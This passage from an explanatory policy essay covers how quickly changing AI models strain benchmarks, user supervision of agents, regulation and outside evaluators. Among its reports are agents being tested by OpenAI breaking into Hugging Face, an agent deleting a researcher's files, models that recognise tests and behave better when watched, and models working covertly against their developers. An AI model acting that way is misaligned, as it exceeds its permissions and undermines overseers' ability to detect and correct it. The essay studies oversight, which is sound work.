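Good reporting tells readers how old the evidence is, but it doesn't make the evidence any newer.

### Tests that others can run again

If researchers publish their tasks, prompts and scoring methods, anyone with access to a new model can repeat the study in days. Nobody has to repeat the most expensive part, measuring how well people do. Researchers can also run the old and new models side by side while both are still available, which shows how much of the change in a score comes from the model and how much from changes in the test.

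Publishing a test can spoil it, though, because its questions may end up in the training data of later models. Running a test can also spoil it if the developer keeps what users type. An audit of 255 studies, also cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to OpenAI's models in a single year. A sensible compromise is to publish some of the questions and have an independent body hold back the rest. Universities would also need money to use the best models, and Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to provide it.

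Reviews of research could work in a similar way. In the medical audit, the models covered in reviews were 3.5 quarters older than those in ordinary studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the code behind their map of the field so that others can update it instead of starting again. All of these measures are useful only while the test stays difficult, and METR's expanded set stayed difficult for only a matter of weeks.

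### Trials in which the model is a replaceable part

For randomised trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest either committing to the newest available model at registration and adapting from there, or designing the trial so that the model can be replaced, and studying how people use it.

They don't work out a design, but a hospital might, for example, test a procedure in which AI drafts a diagnosis, a doctor reviews it and a colleague rechecks a random sample. The hospital would specify in advance that a new model may replace the current one once it does at least as well on a fixed set of cases. Staff would record which model handled each patient. At the end, the hospital would know whether the procedure helped across several models, including some that didn't exist when the trial began.

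Changing models during a trial makes the results for each model less precise. If a trial of 900 patients uses three models in turn, each handles about 300, and the estimate for any one model is about 1.7 times as uncertain as if it had handled all 900. Combining the three groups solves this only if the procedure works about equally well with each model. Rare but serious failures might not appear among 300 patients. The ethics committee would also have to approve a rule for changing models, rather than a single model.

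If the results differ greatly from one model to the next, the hospital learns that it can't rely on the trial after the next upgrade. It couldn't have learned this from a conventional trial of a single model.

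## Whether users can supervise systems that keep changing

A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses needs to know which ones to doubt. Checking everything would take about as long as working without AI, so users learn where a system tends to fail, check those cases and trust the rest. An update can change where the system fails without users noticing, even if the new model is better on average.

### How a better model can make a team worse

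Suppose a clerk uses an AI model to read 1,000 invoices a month, 100 of them handwritten. He has learned that the model often misreads handwriting, so he checks every handwritten invoice, corrects all the mistakes he finds, and accepts the typed ones unread. Then the AI supplier switches to a model that reads handwriting much better but sometimes mistakes a subtotal for the total on typed invoices.

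| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 100 handwritten invoices, which the clerk checks | 40 | 5 |
| Mistakes on 900 typed invoices, which he doesn't | 10 | 25 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy after the clerk's corrections | 99% | 97.5% |

The model makes fewer mistakes than before, but more than twice as many get past the clerk, who now spends his time checking invoices that hardly need it.

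He could find out by checking some typed invoices at random, but it would take a while. In a sample of 100, he would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. With the old model the chance was already about 70%, so finding one mistake wouldn't show that anything had changed.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people recruited online judged items with the help of an AI whose mistakes followed a pattern they could learn. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The teams did better if the new AI's mistakes fitted the old pattern, but they could do worse than before the update if it made mistakes where the old one had been reliable.

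Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it doesn't introduce new errors, and they measure this with a score:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right.

If the old invoice model read all 25 of the newly misread typed invoices correctly, and the five remaining handwriting mistakes are old ones, the score is 925 / 950, or about 97%. The team still got worse, because all the new errors were in invoices that nobody was checking. A high score is therefore not enough unless one also knows what users check.

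The researchers then tested ordinary machine-learning methods on three high-stakes prediction tasks: whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would fail to repay. The updates were not compatible. Standard training rewards a model for being right overall and takes no account of which cases its predecessor got right. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty:

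training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right.

A larger λ (lambda) puts more weight on keeping the new model correct where its predecessor was correct, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. They found that developers could often gain a good deal of compatibility while giving up little accuracy.

These were small models that chose between two answers. A chatbot may have thousands of acceptable replies to one question, and an agent can finish a task in many ways, so it is much harder to list what the old model got right. The basic problem still applies, since users of chatbots and agents also rely on experience to decide what to check.

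### What happened to ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such changes in a language model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, which Futurism's *Model Behavior* quotes, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The paper became famous because many people wrongly took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

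The test was seriously flawed because every number in it was prime, as *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* explains. A model that could not do the mathematics would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". The current version of the paper also tests composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix of primes and composites. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

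The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that a computer could run directly dropped by more than 40%, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported Narayanan's objection that some failed only because GPT-4 had added an explanation to the code. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, he and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with the right prompt) from its behaviour (how it responds to a particular prompt). Developers regularly retrain models in ways that change behaviour a lot and capability very little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts in June to get the same capability out of GPT-4. Zou, one of the paper's three authors, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to call either model better or worse in general.

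The study didn't show a loss of capability, as its critics pointed out, but a model's behaviour matters at least as much to somebody supervising it. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically could have seen that software break in June because GPT-4 had added prose around the code, even though the code itself was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance on prime numbers to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A user who had learned in March to give that instruction would have had to notice that it no longer worked.

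### Updates and retirements

ChatGPT users now have many more changes to keep up with. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list these changes within five weeks, not counting a new voice model. Work and Codex are the parts of ChatGPT for longer office and programming tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna arrive in Work and Codex |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol arrives in Work and Codex |
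| 7 October | GPT-6 begins answering ordinary chats, using Sol for most paid plans and Luna for free users from the next day |
| 16 October | GPT-6 Pro gains the ability to split a task among several agents |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra arrives in Work and Codex |

Some of these models were only added as menu options, and the Codex desktop program keeps whichever model the user has picked by hand. People who rely on the default settings have less control. After 26 October, one of the presets would give some subscribers Terra instead of Sol. The notes describe what each model does better but not which new mistakes to look out for. OpenAI may not know which mistakes those are, since that depends partly on what each user has stopped checking.

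Retiring a model is more disruptive, because users can't go back to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected because they had built their work around the older model or become attached to it. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that is still several hundred thousand people.

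Developers who build products on a model tend to get better terms than ordinary subscribers. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to them after removing it from ChatGPT, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Developers can often stay on a dated version, or snapshot, while they test its replacement. Ordinary subscribers usually can't do this, though they may depend on a model just as heavily.

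Advance notice of a model's replacement helps more if people can use both models before the switch. If the clerk ran the old and new invoice models side by side for a month, the models would disagree on about 70 of 1,000 invoices. By checking only those, he would find all 25 of the new mistakes on typed invoices and soon see that they involved subtotals. In two weeks he would find about a dozen, probably enough to notice the pattern. If he had a month's notice but no access to the new model, he couldn't make this comparison.

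Comparing outputs works for tasks with short answers. Someone who uses a model for advice would have to read two long replies to every question and decide whether the differences mattered. Comparing agents is harder still, because two agents given the same task could both book the same flight.

### Agents that act through users' accounts

A chatbot's mistake usually does no damage until somebody acts on it. An agent can send an email or buy something itself, so its user has to decide beforehand what it may do without approval. Companies are now selling these agents to the general public.

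Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier. Muse works in a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud and can connect to a user's other accounts. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that demand was so high that Meta had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

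Fewer people use Muse regularly than have set up an account. Around the start of October, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Three weeks later Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about a quarter of people who had created a Muse used it daily, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian news article. That would be roughly 2.5 million people, still a lot for a six-week-old product.

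Zuckerberg also said that many users had connected their email or calendars, and took this as a sign that they trusted Muse's security. They may well trust it, but they can't yet know much about how it fails. If Muse makes a serious mistake once in every 500 tasks, a user who gives it five tasks a day has about a one in three chance of seeing one in the first six weeks. Most of these users would see no serious mistakes in that time and conclude that there was little to worry about in connecting their accounts.

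OpenAI has moved more gradually with Dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. It launched them on 29 September for its more expensive plans. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the $20-a-month plan.

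Shopping spread faster. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November that Dots could make purchases for US subscribers on the Pro plans, and subscribers on the cheaper plan got the feature 19 days later. For now, users must review the items and the total, choose a card and approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) notes that the company expects users to delegate more over time. Nineteen days is little time to learn which purchases people can safely stop checking, though this is less urgent while they must approve each one.

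Muse asks before completing a purchase or sending an email but does tasks it classes as low-risk without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. A Meta executive told Engadget that users "just have to get more and more comfortable" with giving it access to more. This is good advice only if users grow comfortable by seeing how the agent handles difficult cases, and not merely out of habit.

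Even experts misjudge agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. An agent can also get its user into trouble while doing what the user asked. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user of Muse or Dots therefore needs to know the rules of every site the agent visits as well as the agent's weaknesses.

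### How carefully people check

The most detailed figures on how people review agents' actions come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

If 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after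 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. But real users' settings suggest they don't much want to review commands either. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

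People did pay attention to larger decisions. When Claude presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. So it is probably better to ask people a few questions about what an agent will do than hundreds about how it will do it. Meta's executives told Axios that they had designed Muse with this in mind, because people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex.

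Experienced users also supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. As people gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually and let the agent run for longer, sometimes for more than 40 minutes, but they also interrupted it more often. This looks like the invoice clerk's strategy of trusting most of the work and stepping in where experience suggests trouble. The strategy is a sensible use of limited attention, but an incompatible update damages it most because the signs of trouble may change with the model.

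It is hard to know how far any of this applies to Muse and Dots. Programmers understand their tools better than most people who shop with an agent. But a £900 hotel room is easier to recognise as a mistake than a dangerous command, which can look much like a harmless one. A consumer agent may also ask for approval a few times a day rather than dozens of times an hour. Meta and OpenAI could find out by running the same experiment on their own users, with a wrong item in the basket in place of a dangerous command.

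### Whether better models need less supervision

One could object that all this matters less with each new model, because users don't need to learn a long list of weaknesses and tricks if newer models make fewer mistakes and understand plain requests. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the model behind Dots as built to understand what users mean.

The Claude Code experiment supports this objection. If users catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, then a new model that proposes 13.6% fewer of them is as safe with no review as the old model was with it. Users who weren't applying their knowledge of the old model lose little when an update makes that knowledge outdated. The invoice clerk, by contrast, was catching 40 of the old model's 50 mistakes, so a new model would have to make 80% fewer mistakes to be as safe without him. A new model is therefore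 most likely to make things worse where people supervise well, such as in skilled work where they have used the same system for a long time.

If models understood instructions better, that would prevent some of the trouble ChatGPT's users had in 2023, when a prompt that worked in March could fail in June. It would help less with problems the user didn't foresee. A good model will obey an instruction never to spend more than £200, but it might still mistake a subtotal for the total, and users are unlikely to write a rule against that mistake until it has happened.

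Reliability also changes what people delegate. A clerk who finds that a new model reads invoices almost perfectly may let it pay them as well. His knowledge of how it reads invoices doesn't cover how it makes payments, so he has to start learning again, even though the model is better at everything he used it for before. The better model is still a benefit, but users' knowledge can stay limited however reliable models become.

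Developers are handing much of the routine checking to software. Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and in late October it announced the same for most of its apps. Muse has a separate system called Sentinel that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user, and OpenAI runs a check before Dots act. Automated checking is probably an improvement for routine actions, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught. But the software will have its own weaknesses, which may change when the developer updates it. Users will also see fewer of an agent's mistakes and have fewer chances to learn from them, so they will have less practice when they review high-stakes changes to live systems, which Anthropic still recommends they do themselves.

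## Whether regulators can keep up with new and unreleased models

People who distrust an updated model can try it before they rely on it, but regulators often have to write rules for models that nobody has built yet, and they may never get to examine a model that its developer uses only internally. Slow legislatures account for less of the resulting delay than people usually assume.

### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

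The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. The proposal based its rules on what an AI system is for, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added such a chapter before reaching a deal in December 2023.

California moved much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added its main duties for frontier developers that July, and the law took effect less than six months later. Wiener had a head start because the governor had vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after a long public argument. SB 53 also requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model when they release it, and protect whistleblowers. The leading companies were already doing much of this voluntarily.

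| Date | Step | A leading public model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on its main terms | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | EU governments give final approval | GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | o1 |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models apply | o3 |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | GPT-5 |
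| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | Claude Fable 5 |
| December 2027 | Most EU rules for high-risk uses apply, after a postponement | Not yet known |

The Commission could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators agreed on the rules after only 12 months, but the duties did not apply for another 20, and the Commission could not enforce them for 12 more.

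The rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, will take effect even later. They were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

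### How different kinds of rule have aged

The AI Act's computing threshold has aged badly. As Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators agreed on that figure, at about twice the threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a given ability takes C operations today, and better methods divide the requirement by k each year, then after t years it takes

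C / k^t.

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, in line with past estimates. In the two and a half years since the Act's final approval, the computing needed to match a model trained with 10^25 operations would have fallen by a factor of about 16, to roughly 6 × 10^23. A developer could now build a model as capable as the ones legislators had in mind and stay far below the threshold. Meanwhile, the threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025.

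A compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones, and which error matters more depends on the danger. Help with a biological weapon is as harmful from a small model as from a large one, so missed models are the main problem there. For abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold still covers most of the right models, but regulators waste effort on many others. California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, which will have the same trouble later. Legislators foresaw this, so the European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend updates every year.

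Regulators seem not to have foreseen how quickly developers would retire their models. General-purpose models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about a year and a half before that deadline.

Categories based on how AI is used have remained more useful than their critics suggest. An unfair credit score does the same damage whichever model produced it, so a rule about credit scoring doesn't need rewriting for each new model. The categories fit agents less well, because the same agent may sort CVs and book flights without its developer knowing about either.

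Duties to assess risk have lasted best because they don't depend on predicting what models will do. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. That duty took effect 54 days before Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

Companies largely decide what such duties mean, which weakens them. Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards promised in the company's own framework. OpenAI disagreed and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

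### Thresholds that move

A company can also change the wording of its own safety thresholds. Bello gives the example of Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which originally covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups make and use them. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its new model met this description if it was read very literally, though the company did not think the model posed the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. CeSIA, a French non-profit, concluded that a safety threshold does not set a minimum standard if each lab can change it on its own.

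Anthropic may have been right that the old threshold was poorly worded, and if so, it was worth changing. But a company with a model to sell has an interest in that decision, so someone outside the company should have to approve the change. The EU's code of practice doesn't provide for outside approval. It calls for risk tiers based on capabilities but lets each company define its own.

Governments move their thresholds too. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of computing power. China's 2023 draft rules covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and defined the two terms to mean the same thing. Bello objects that if every AI system already counts as superintelligent,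 the word can't mark a level of capability at which closer checks should begin.

Direct measures of capability, a natural replacement for computing thresholds, are difficult to apply. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by being able to copy themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed a computing threshold, which is probably the best argument for keeping one as a first filter.

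### What regulators can see of internal models

The American state laws and the AI Act differ most over models that never go on sale.

| Law | Duties for a model used only inside its developer | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must plan for the risks of internal use and review them before using a model extensively | Confidential summaries of any such risk assessments, normally every three months |
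| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act | Probably none, if the model never reaches the EU market and its internal use affects nobody's rights | Documents and test access, but only for models that the Act covers |

California is ahead of the EU here, but its officials see only a company-written summary of the company's own assessments, and SB 53 gives them no power to test the model themselves. The three months between summaries is also a long time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only 42 days after its staff got it, so the whole period of secret use could have fallen between two summaries. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows by nearly 80% in three months.

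The EU has stronger powers, but they cover fewer models. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and appoint outside experts. The code of practice also calls for developers to assess risks during development if they plan to sell the model in Europe. But if a company kept its best model for its own research, as some people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, that model would probably fall outside the Commission's powers. The AI Act would then cover fewer of the most capable models at the same time as the delay between internal use and public release grew.

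Countries without a frontier developer are in the weakest position. They depend on American companies for access to models, and on American authorities for much of what they know about the models they can't use. They do sometimes see an internal model's output. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. A foreign government could tell from them that the model was very good at mathematics, but not whether it could also break into a power grid.

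Bello wants Canada and the EU to demand this kind of visibility together. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have already backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Bello points out that states can't respond together unless they have defined the threshold and know when a model has crossed it. Joint pressure might work because American companies want to sell in these markets, but it is weaker when a company doesn't plan to sell the model.

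### How embedded evaluators work

Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to let outsiders see internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough: a model can do serious damage inside the company before release, the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator itself, so it isn't neutral, but it gives a good example, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face long before there was a final version to test.

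Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. Six days later it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

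The arrangement with METR is further along. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator.

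OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developer and checking whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

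Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators, but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. The evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, for particular projects. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so to Mowshowitz it looks more like a contract than an inspection.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

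Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave if METR annoys it.

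Gyges also criticizes METR's finances. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free tokens for using the companies' models, which Gyges considers equivalent to cash. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to a charity whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

METR's published work is the best evidence that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and wrote that the assessment did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey. In November METR contradicted the company again, suggesting, as Brinsa recounts, that describing the speedup in Anthropic's research as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less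 than 2. An evaluator afraid of losing access to the company would probably not have raised this. But these criticisms don't answer the objection that METR can't make the company do anything.

That is also Karpf's objection to the comparison with bank examiners. An American bank can't send its examiners away, and it has to pay fees that fund their agency, so it has no say over their salaries. Examiners keep nearly all their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish its findings but lacks the examiners' power. Supervisors don't always use that power, though. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had not forced it to deal with them.

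A public report is less useful if the company redacts the evidence behind it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR had deeper access to Anthropic alone, and most of its best evidence was redacted. Evaluators with better access may simply see more that a company wants to hide. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that they depended on redacted material, and list which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

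Readers then have to take METR's word for the rest. A regulator wouldn't have to if the law gave it the unredacted report and required it to keep the contents secret. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern would not apply to a regulator that kept the information secret.

The skill to evaluate models is harder to supply. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Evaluators may also have to test the software around a model, since good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Few people can do this work. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, advises the EU's AI Office under contract, and works with the UK AI Security Institute,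 which also helps fund it. If METR misses a risk, several institutions may miss it too.

Political misuse of evaluations is a small danger while companies choose their own evaluators. The danger would grow if a government appointed them, because an official could use an inspection to harass a company or learn its secrets. Letting companies choose from a list of authorised groups would reduce that risk, but would bring back some of the worry about evaluators' independence.

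### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks it calls for:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
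2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers training, so on paper it applies to models the public can't use. It also extends the idea of outside evaluation to companies that had promised less than Anthropic. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

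The accord's supporters disagree about what they signed. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Because the accord did not go through Congress, it was quick to adopt, but it can lapse just as easily. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, even though they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. If so, the accord's standard for outside evaluation is fairly low.

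### Testing before release

The compulsory testing that Amodei proposed in June is modelled on the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Unlike embedded evaluation, this testing would come with the power to block or reverse a release.

The United States already has a voluntary system for testing models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for voluntary reviews, and they finished on time. The White House briefed the leading companies on it a few days later but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release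 of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers complained. Officials have good reasons to keep particular test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the review procedure.

The FAA's record in aviation suggests that AI regulators could struggle to keep up with new models. The FAA can take between five and nine years to certify a new aircraft type, while Anthropic released at least four models in under eight months. The FAA has also struggled to match the expertise of the companies it regulates, and it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to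 hand similar work to the companies it regulates.

The FAA has one advantage that an AI regulator would lack. An aircraft can't carry passengers until the agency has certified it, but a developer can use a model for its own research long before releasing it. Amodei's November proposals would address this by letting the government block internal use as well.

A government could abuse that power for political ends. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. In June the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a weakness that, according to the company, gave users little they couldn't get from rival products. Amodei would limit the power to four named risks and add protections against favouritism. Those limits would help a company in court, but if it took six months to win, its model would have lost most of its commercial life.

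### Which delays need which remedy

The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June with almost no delay from lawmaking, so the case is a useful test of what speed can achieve. But if Anthropic's account is right, officials with more expertise might have compared Fable with its competitors first and not imposed the controls.

Lawmaking is the main cause of delay where no legal duty exists yet, as with compulsory outside testing in the United States. Legislators can shorten the delay by letting an agency update thresholds and by setting shorter grace periods. They can also let states make their own rules. California produced its law in a year, and Mowshowitz supports Amodei in opposing any broad federal ban on state rules for frontier AI. Such a ban would block the fastest available route to new rules.

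Once a law exists, a lack of expertise becomes the larger problem. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months because the standards weren't ready, long after legislators had finished debating them. The two Chinese laboratories reached opposite conclusions about models that anyone could download, so neither a new law nor better access would have resolved the disagreement. Regulators need more skilled staff, salaries that can compete with the companies', and agreed testing methods. A compulsory fee on developers, like the one that pays for bank examiners, could fund this without letting the companies choose their inspectors.

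The main obstacle to overseeing internal models is access. California already has a law that covers them, but even excellent state staff would still be reading summaries that the companies wrote. The remedy is to give regulators a legal right to know when a developer starts using a new model internally, to read evaluators' unredacted reports and to send in evaluators whom the company can't dismiss. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. Lawmakers will have to decide how much of it to adopt, given that the evaluators would inspect Anthropic.

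## Whether incidents still teach lessons after a model is replaced

A right to send in evaluators matters most after an accident, when a company has the strongest reason to limit what outsiders see. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a detailed account, and outside researchers published their own. But the researchers had access only because OpenAI had invited them, and they couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

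### From an accident to a safer system

For an accident to make later systems safer, somebody has to detect it and report it outside the organisation, and investigators have to collect the evidence and find the cause. The organisation then has to change what it does and check that the change works on the next system. When an aircraft or a medical device fails, others of the same type are usually still in use when the investigation ends, so a fix protects people immediately, but a frontier model may be out of use by then.

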